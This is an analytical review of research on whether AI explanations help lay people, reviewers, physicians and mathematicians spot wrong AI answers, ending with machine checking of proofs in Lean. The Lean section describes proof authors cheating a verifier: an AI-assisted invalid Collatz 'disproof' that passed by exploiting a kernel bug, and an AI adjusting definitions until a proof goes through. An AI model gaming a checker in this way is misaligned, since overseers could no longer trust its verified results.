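To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark whether the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five results where Fok and Weld think the explanation let people check the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the team also did better when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

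The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. They count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for stock prices or logic puzzles. These choices are reasonable, but someone else might have chosen differently, especially for the logic puzzles. A stricter test would be to measure how long readers need to check each kind of explanation, then predict which kinds will help.

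### How good the checking has to be

Simple arithmetic shows when checking pays off. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and a reader working alone is right on a share h. The reader accepts correct answers at the hit rate H and wrong ones at the false-positive rate F, and answers the question alone after rejecting the model's answer. If the reader does equally well on all rejected questions, then

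team accuracy = aH + a(1 − H)h + (1 − a)(1 − F)h

The first term is the correct answers that the reader accepts. The second is the correct answers that the reader rejects but then finds independently, and the third is the wrong answers that the reader rejects and corrects. The team does better than the model alone if

(1 − a)(1 − F)h > a(1 − H)(1 − h)

The model's errors that the reader fixes are on the left, and the correct answers that the reader replaces with wrong ones are on the right.

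With a maze, the reader can check the model's answer almost perfectly. If the model is right 70% of the time and the reader alone is right 60% of the time, the two together will be right 88% of the time if the reader checks perfectly, and 70% if the reader accepts every answer.

Now suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the same reader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This is fairly good discrimination, with a d' of about 1.8, but team accuracy is only 93.3%, worse than the model alone. The reader fixes about 2 errors in every 100 questions and introduces almost 4. The better the model, the fewer false alarms the reader can afford, so an explanation that merely gives some useful hints may not be enough. (A reader might still be worth having if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.)

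### Tests with predictions and reasoning traces

The experiment with different persuasive styles fits Fok and Weld's theory. GPT-4o could point to a student's study time and absences, but those were already in the table that participants saw. No explanation could let them verify whether the student had passed. Participants relied on the model more but did not become more accurate.

Step-by-step reasoning is a harder case because a reader can check some steps without being able to solve the whole problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to lay participants who had finished high school. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four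 of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Another saw R1's reasoning trace, the raw text it produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's gave points on both sides. The last column of the table shows discrimination, calculated from the published rates using the formula.

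| What readers saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Points for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw a reasoning trace accepted more correct answers, but no more wrong ones, than readers who saw only the answer. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) for readers who saw no explanation. These results seem to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, a conclusion they also draw about one-sided arguments.

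Readers accepted wrong answers most often with the one-sided argument, so it looks somewhat more dangerous. But each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments and could easily be off by 10 points, so the differences in how often readers accepted wrong answers could all be chance. Discrimination was also poor in every group, far below the 1.26 for clinicians judging medical solutions.

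If traces do help readers, their untidiness may be the reason. In the 44% of cases where readers said the trace did not help them understand the answer, they accepted 36% of answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. Perhaps some readers took a confused trace as a sign that R1 was having trouble with the question. A summary could remove that sign, and Palod and colleagues point out that several leading AI companies show users something closer to a summary than the raw trace.

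A trace might help experts more because they could check more of the steps, but they might also need it less. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged R1 correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. However, few participants said they already knew the solution, and someone who knows the answer to an exam question is in a better position than most experts who consult a model about a hard case.

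### Reviewers of new ideas

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing experts. In an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, 228 reviewers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

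The researchers classified 72 of the reviewers as experts and 156 as community members. Reviewers counted as experts if they were linked to MIT Solve as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. These experts probably knew what the programme was looking for, but didn't necessarily have training in health care.

Reviewers who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Adding written reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which reviewers could check against the facts in the proposal. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, reviewers followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. This is roughly what Fok and Weld's theory would predict, since reasons can persuade more easily when there is little to check. The effects were similar for experts and community members.

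The researchers also tracked mouse activity. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, reviewers who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. The reasons may have given attentive reviewers something to check. But reviewers who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find support for their view.

Following GPT-4 more often is a problem only if it makes decisions worse, so the researchers compared the reviewers' decisions with those of an expert panel. In the latest version of their working paper, they conclude that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). A black-box recommendation is one without reasons. Reviewers who saw reasons were particularly likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, and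 they turned down more proposals that the panel thought worth advancing.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reviewers agreed with GPT-4's recommendations about 75% of the time, whether or not they saw its reasons. Reviewers who never saw the recommendations made the same decision 54% of the time. The reasons therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. Reviewers who saw reasons also advanced fewer proposals that the four-member panel would have rejected. The same shift could be useful in tasks where the main danger is approving something bad, such as checking for fraud.

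The same researchers reported a somewhat different result in an earlier account of the experiment, the 2025 conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Over 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than reviewers without it. In both accounts, adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone, but the earlier result makes it less certain that reasons cancelled out the recommendation's benefit.

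The reference label is also less certain than an exam answer key. Nobody knows which of the 48 proposals would have succeeded, so a "wrong" rejection is one that the four people on the panel disagreed with. If GPT-4 rejected a proposal because of a real weakness that the panel missed, a reviewer who agreed with GPT-4 would be marked wrong.

The similar results for experts and community members cast doubt on whether experience alone protects people from persuasive reasons. They are weaker evidence about subject knowledge, because a connection to MIT Solve is a poor measure of it. Experiments that give doctors wrong advice about medical cases test the effect of subject knowledge more directly.

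## Doctors given wrong AI advice: four experiments with different answers

In four recent experiments, doctors received AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and the main results conflict. In one, primary care physicians were about as accurate after wrong advice as before it. In another, physicians who had taken a course on AI did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. In a third, step-by-step reasoning from the AI made radiologists more accurate, but in the fourth, written explanations of chest X-rays made doctors and medical students more likely to accept a wrong finding. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the teams measured and what they compared the wrong advice with.

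### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

The largest experiment is the only one that tested both lay people and doctors. In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint's main figures match those in a news report on the published version, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

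An image-recognition system made each diagnosis. Participants saw the diagnosis with either a confidence level, a heatmap of the areas that influenced the system, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The prompt gave GPT-4V the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons in a few bullet points, listing only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V was therefore writing arguments for a diagnosis that another system had already made.

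The lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI's advice was right for ten moles and wrong for two. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Accuracy improved on the moles with right advice but fell by a larger amount on the two with wrong advice.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
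|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the advice was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, as they would if they made people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell right from wrong. The evidence that text is worse than a bare diagnosis is modest, though. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two could be chance (p = 0.11). Only the overall swing from gain to loss was significantly larger with text.

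The explanations rarely described features that were not there. More often, they cited standard warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation reasonably described the mole's two halves as not matching.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint gives some support for this in cases where the AI was right. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations, and poorly rated text raised accuracy by roughly 10 points more than poorly rated heatmaps or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, however, well-rated text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than well-rated heatmaps did, while the effects of poorly rated text and poorly rated heatmaps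 did not clearly differ. These are a few results from many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

The physicians, who had practised for six years on average, had a much harder task. They saw a photograph without the patient's history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three choices was right 16.1% of the time. With AI advice, which was right in about four cases out of five, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

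Wrong advice changed the accuracy of the physicians' first choice by about 2 points or less in every format. Written explanations helped them least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a bare diagnosis, but that difference could also be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". In their account, physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form a belief.

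### Why the physicians' accuracy could hardly fall

This conclusion is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is poor evidence for it. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. If physicians and lay people both adopted wrong advice 40% of the time, regardless of their initial answers, lay accuracy on those cases would fall 28 points, from 69.7% to about 42%, while physicians' accuracy would fall less than 5 points, from 11.5% to about 7%. The largest possible drop for physicians was probably even smaller than 11.5 points, because images that confused the AI may have been harder for them too.

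The accuracy score also could not capture every change of mind, because a physician could switch from one wrong diagnosis to another without affecting it. Lay people had only two answers to choose from, so giving up a correct answer always lowered their accuracy.

The physicians also seem to have been reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first, even when it was right. If wrong advice left their accuracy unchanged, the published figures imply that with right advice their first choice was correct only about 40% of the time, but one of their three diagnoses was correct about 70% of the time. Many physicians probably kept their own diagnosis at the top and added the AI's below it. Doing the same with wrong advice would leave their first choice unchanged, but it would show general caution about AI advice rather than an ability to spot bad advice.

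Xu and colleagues also tried to measure deference, the tendency to adopt the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. They called participants deferential if they misjudged every case in which the AI's advice was wrong. This measure works reasonably well for the moles, because a lay person of average ability who ignored the AI would misjudge both moles that came with wrong advice only about 9% of the time.

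The measure works badly for the physicians, who saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. If those cases were as hard as the others, an average physician who ignored the AI completely would still have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. The measure mostly picks out physicians who could not make the diagnosis, which may be why the "deferential" physicians had also done worse without AI.

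The same problem affects the comparison with medical students, which was meant to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). Students may have deferred more, but if they knew less dermatology, they would also have missed more of these cases without AI advice.

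A better test would count how often a physician's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues came closer, because physicians who began with correct answers often gave them up when wrong advice looked well sourced.

Written explanations may also have helped the primary care physicians judge how likely they were to be right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), even when the AI was wrong. But the statistics suggest that the higher correlation comes from only about 26 physicians. It also seems to compare physicians with one another, so it may mean that better diagnosticians were more confident, not that each physician knew which answers to doubt.

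### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Physicians who have learned about AI's mistakes might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

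Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources, but didn't have to. Half the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were supposed to be subtle but serious, and detectable by trained doctors.

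The physicians given the original advice scored 90.5% for their top diagnosis, and those given the advice with planted errors scored 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points, with a confidence interval from 10.0 to 26.6. A broader score for diagnostic reasoning also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. It was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the planted errors.

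These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the cases in the second group had none. According to another copy of the registration, on MedPath, a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, but the spread of the scores suggests that nearly every answer earned full marks or nothing. If so, about 12 of the 132 diagnoses were wrong in the group with the original advice, and about 31 of 132 in the second group. If the second group did as well as the first on cases without planted errors, its 19 or so extra mistakes all came from the 66 cases with planted errors, so a planted error led to an extra wrong diagnosis almost 30% of the time.

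The rate may have been higher among physicians who read the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the rest were unaffected, a planted error produced an extra mistake about 40% of the time among physicians who consulted ChatGPT.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it is harder to say how much worse the physicians did than they would have done on their own. If they would have scored 76% on their own, good advice raised their score by 14 points and the planted errors only cancelled that benefit. If they would have scored 90%, the errors caused the whole loss. Qazi's group had earlier run a trial with 60 AI-trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, but a score from a different trial is a poor substitute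 for a control group.

Either way, the physicians did not reliably catch mistakes they had the training to catch. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it. The same group has tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis without a list of options to choose from.

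The control group of 24 had no AI help. The others saw advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. The "standard output" gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second ranked five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, and judged its diagnoses and its explanations separately.

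| | Standard output | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81% | 75% | 94% |
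| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25% | 63% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice and override GPT-4's errors. This seems right when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not with the standard output. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or none.

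Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw its standard output because of the cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. Based on the pooled published percentages, radiologists followed its right diagnoses about 92% of the time with the reasoning and 89% without it. They therefore correctly followed GPT-4 in about 74% of all diagnoses with the reasoning and 67% without it. That gap is almost exactly the 7.2-point difference in overall accuracy between the two groups, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right.

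So asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave the radiologists slightly better advice, which they were slightly more willing to accept. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that they checked the reasoning and found its flaws. GPT-4 on its own did better than any of the groups, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning would have scored higher by always accepting its diagnosis.

Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a ranked list. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, yet radiologists usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. This may explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but it doesn't explain why they passed over the right diagnosis when it was listed second. GPT-4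 also got different cases wrong in each format, so its wrong first suggestions in the list may have been more believable than its wrong answers in the other formats.

The correctness of the explanation made less difference than the correctness of the diagnosis. With the ranked list, radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when its explanation was also wrong. They may have had trouble judging the explanations or looked mainly at the diagnosis. There were also so few cases with a wrong diagnosis that one or two unusual patients could explain the pattern.

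To compare the formats, Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy on these cases was 78% without AI, 90% with the standard output, 96% with the ranked list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage over the other formats, which supports the view that differences in GPT-4's accuracy explain much of the main result. But the comparison adds little about wrong advice. The percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of them, since radiologists with its help got nearly all of them right.

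In a separate analysis, the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two formats, but that lead was no longer significant when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. The gain over having no AI is the best supported of these results.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied whether explanations help people decide if a particular piece of advice is right. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, along with some information about the patient and a finding, such as pneumonia, suggested by an AI system. They then said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

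The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for 20 of the X-rays. They also saw a sentence or two of text for another 20, a heatmap for another 20, and both for the remaining 20. The text came from a model trained on hospital radiology reports, not from a chatbot. Three experienced radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

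Accuracy did not differ clearly between the four formats when averaged over right and wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants agreed with 67.3% of suggestions when they saw only text, and with an average of 63.8% in the other formats. Text seems to have made them more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested, as with the lay people judging moles.

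Wrong suggestions were most misleading when the text explaining them was relatively accurate. For example, the text might correctly describe a cloudy patch at the base of a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with these suggestions than when they saw no explanation.

Inaccurate explanations could be useful, because a heatmap highlighting an irrelevant part of the lung is a sign that something has gone wrong. Inaccurate heatmaps helped participants somewhat, but inaccurate text helped them less. Participants did best when they saw heatmaps and text together, and the explanations were accurate for right suggestions and inaccurate for wrong ones. Their accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Perhaps the heatmap gave them something to check the text against.

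Participants' preferences were a poor guide. On average, they ranked text alone best and heatmaps alone worst. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same system made all the suggestions.

Most of these differences are only a few points, and many barely reach statistical significance. The main results combine doctors and students, so they show little about how the two groups differ. The study also doesn't measure whether the AI made anyone better or worse than they would have been alone, because every X-ray came with a suggestion.

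### Seeing the AI's advice before deciding

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may look only for signs that support it. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of two orders. Some made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Others saw the advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

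Among physicians who got written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The increase among lay people was smaller, averaging 8.4 points across the four formats, and could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI calls the order effect a weak point in physicians' defense against wrong advice, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

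The recommendation is sensible, but the result behind it could easily be due to chance. With 153 physicians divided among four formats and two orders, each group had about 19 people, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four physicians. The flaw in the measure of deference probably does not explain the difference, because physicians in both orders should have been equally skilled on average.

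The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Physicians who saw the advice first were 2 points less accurate, with a confidence interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better. The difference for lay people was half a point.

Waiting also has a drawback when the advice is usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues in which diagnostic suggestions made general practitioners more accurate if they came early, but did little once the doctors had formed their own hypotheses. Committing to a diagnosis first may protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes cause.

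### Why the results differ

| | Xu and colleagues (physicians) | Qazi and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues | Kayser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 primary care physicians | 44 AI-trained physicians | 101 radiologists | 85 doctors and medical students |
| Task | Name a skin condition from a photograph | Diagnose a written case | Diagnose from a short text and scans | Judge whether a suggested finding is present |
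| Accuracy without AI | 11.5% | Not measured | Roughly 62% to 68% | Not measured |
| Wrong advice | The AI's own errors, in two or three of 12 cases | Planted errors, in three of six cases | GPT-4's own errors, in four to seven of 20 cases | The AI's own errors, in 30% of cases |
| Main comparison | Accuracy without AI | Unaltered advice | No AI, and other formats | Other formats, and no explanation |
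| Timing of advice | Before or after a first diagnosis | Optional, during the case | Before the only diagnosis | Before the only answer |

(The radiologists' accuracy without AI is an estimate from the gains and the rates at which they followed GPT-4.)

Task difficulty probably explains most of the contrast between the first two columns. Wrong advice had little effect on the accuracy of the primary care physicians, who were nearly always wrong anyway. It had a large effect in Pakistan, where physicians given good advice scored 90%. The two groups could therefore have responded to wrong advice in the same way.

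Planting the errors made this contrast greater. An AI system's own mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, which doctors might also get wrong without it. Planted errors can fall on cases that doctors would otherwise diagnose correctly, so they can lower accuracy more. They may also be easier or harder to notice than natural mistakes, depending on how skilfully the researchers wrote them. The advice also contained serious errors in half of the cases, which is far more than ChatGPT would normally produce on cases like these, judging by how well physicians did with its unaltered advice.

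The choice of comparison matters just as much. Comparing wrong advice with right advice measures the harm from the wrong advice plus the lost benefit of the right advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice isolates the harm, but this works only if doctors are right reasonably often on their own. The radiologists come closest to this, but even their rates of following GPT-4 overstate its influence, because some would have made the same wrong diagnosis without it.

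Explanations appeared to help the radiologists but mislead the participants who read chest X-rays. A likely reason is that GPT-4 gave the radiologists better advice when it reasoned step by step, while the chest X-ray suggestions were equally accurate in every format. Differences in timing are unlikely to explain much, because both groups saw the advice before they committed to an answer.

Expertise seems to give some protection, although the best evidence comes from outside these four experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were about as accurate when the suggestion was right, at 80%, but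 fell to 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions, although these came with no written explanation to persuade them.

The four experiments give good reason to think that doctors often fail to filter out wrong advice, even with specialist training or a course on AI. They don't reliably measure how often this happens or show that written explanations are the main cause. Lay people lost 14.6 points when given only a wrong diagnosis and 21.1 when it came with text, so most of the loss did not depend on the text. For the chest X-rays, text alone was somewhat worse than the visual formats, and radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at about the same rate with or without detailed reasoning.

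More consistently, doctors made little use of faults in the text to spot wrong advice. Primary care physicians' results were similar whether dermatologists had rated the explanations as good or poor, and radiologists were sometimes more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when its explanation was also wrong. Inaccurate text was also less useful as a warning than an inaccurate heatmap. When doctors rejected wrong advice, they may have relied mainly on their own judgment of the case, which would help least on the cases they find hardest.

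## Mathematical proofs: expert reading compared with machine checking

A mathematical proof explains why a theorem must be true. One false step makes the proof invalid, even if the theorem is true. Mathematicians usually judge a proof by reading it, much as doctors judge a chatbot's reasons for a diagnosis, but they can also rewrite it as a formal proof, in a language that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how software checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Fluent or confident writing cannot affect this check, so proofs offer a rare chance to compare it with experts' verdicts on the same explanation.

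### A proof with one false step

Here is an invented proof that the square root of 12 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it.

1. Suppose the square root of 12 equals p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Squaring both sides gives p² = 12q², so 12 divides p².
3. Therefore 12 divides p, and p = 12k for some whole number k.
4. Substituting gives 144k² = 12q², so q² = 12k².
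5. So q² is even, which means that q is even. But p = 12k is even too, so p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts step 1.

The theorem is true, but step 3 does not follow from step 2. For example, 12 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. With 4 in place of 12, the same argument would imply that the square root of 4 is irrational, when it is 2.

A fluent reader could easily miss this because the textbook proof for the square root of 2 has the same structure. The matching step in that proof is valid because 2 is prime, and any prime that divides p² also divides p. Someone who knows that proof may recognise the pattern and supply the reason for step 3 from memory. Nothing afterwards looks wrong, since the other steps are valid and the conclusion is correct.

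Most mathematicians would probably catch the error in a proof this short. But a research paper can have hundreds of steps like the faulty one, and experts may not read mainly by checking each step. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes expertise as a store of mental pictures that mathematicians refine by trying to break them. Friedman once explained a problem to a famous mathematician, who worked out in one conversation which conditions it needed, which had taken Friedman and an adviser months. Such intuition should help experts detect a false theorem, but it may help less with finding a bad step in the proof of a true one.

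### What Lean checks

Lean is the formal language most popular with mathematicians. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement as code, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib or adding new ones. They then write the proof, often with commands that fill in routine steps automatically. Lean turns this into a complete record of the argument, which a small program called the kernel checks. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a mistake in the automatic commands can't make an invalid proof pass, because the result depends only on the kernel.

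The faulty proof above would fail at step 3. Mathlib has a rule that if a prime number divides p², it also divides p, but to use it the author would have to prove that 12 is prime. Any other route from step 2 to step 3 would fail too, because the rule does not hold for numbers in general.

The Lean manual describes a stricter tool, Comparator, for cases where the author of a proof might be trying to cheat. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement separately. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer, runs it through the kernel again, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. According to a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it also guarantees that the proof uses no axioms outside a permitted list. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, so without this rule an author could assume the theorem instead of proving it.

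The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and exploited a flaw in the kernel, according to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, Comparator can also run a second kernel. A false proof would then have to pass both kernels.

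### What people still have to judge

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, although it has no valid proof.

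That mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be true automatically, and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Reading the statement on the screen may not be enough either. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one line of code can redefine the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts and displays a proof of "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel has made no error, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0, but a reader would think Lean had proved something absurd.

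Some statements also depend on many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The AI company Axiom produced a formal version, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it has 43.1 million lines. According to Xena, a person would need to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. That is roughly one line for every 7,700 in the whole proof.

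Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against accidental slips, because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false. It would be weaker evidence if an AI system had been free to adjust the definitions until it found a proof.

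The project also showed that expert readers can miss problems. Cureton and colleagues found one in a published argument for a component theorem of the classification, and they had to prove that part another way.

### Mathematicians grading proofs by language models

Most proofs by language models in 2025 had no formal version, so researchers relied on people to grade them. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every answer is a full proof. The prompt included a warning that human judges would grade the proofs and deduct marks for skipping important steps. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks, and the others earned less than 5%.

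A few months later, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 model-written proofs, many of them for problems from prestigious competitions. The human judges accepted 43% of the proofs, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which also reports that human judging was 90.4% accurate. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.4% as a judge. Models were noticeably worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in those of other models.

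If people are equally accurate on valid and invalid proofs, 90.4% accuracy gives a discrimination (d') of about 2.6. That is about twice the 1.26 for clinicians judging medical solutions and close to the 2.9 for programmers who had tested the code themselves. People may judge proofs so well because everything they need is on the page. Still, assuming equal accuracy, about one in eight of the proofs that a judge accepted would be invalid. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, which were also human judgments.

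The researchers also found that a correct final answer was a poor guide to whether the proof was valid. A model that wrote the faulty proof that the square root of 12 is irrational would get full marks if it were graded only on its final answer.

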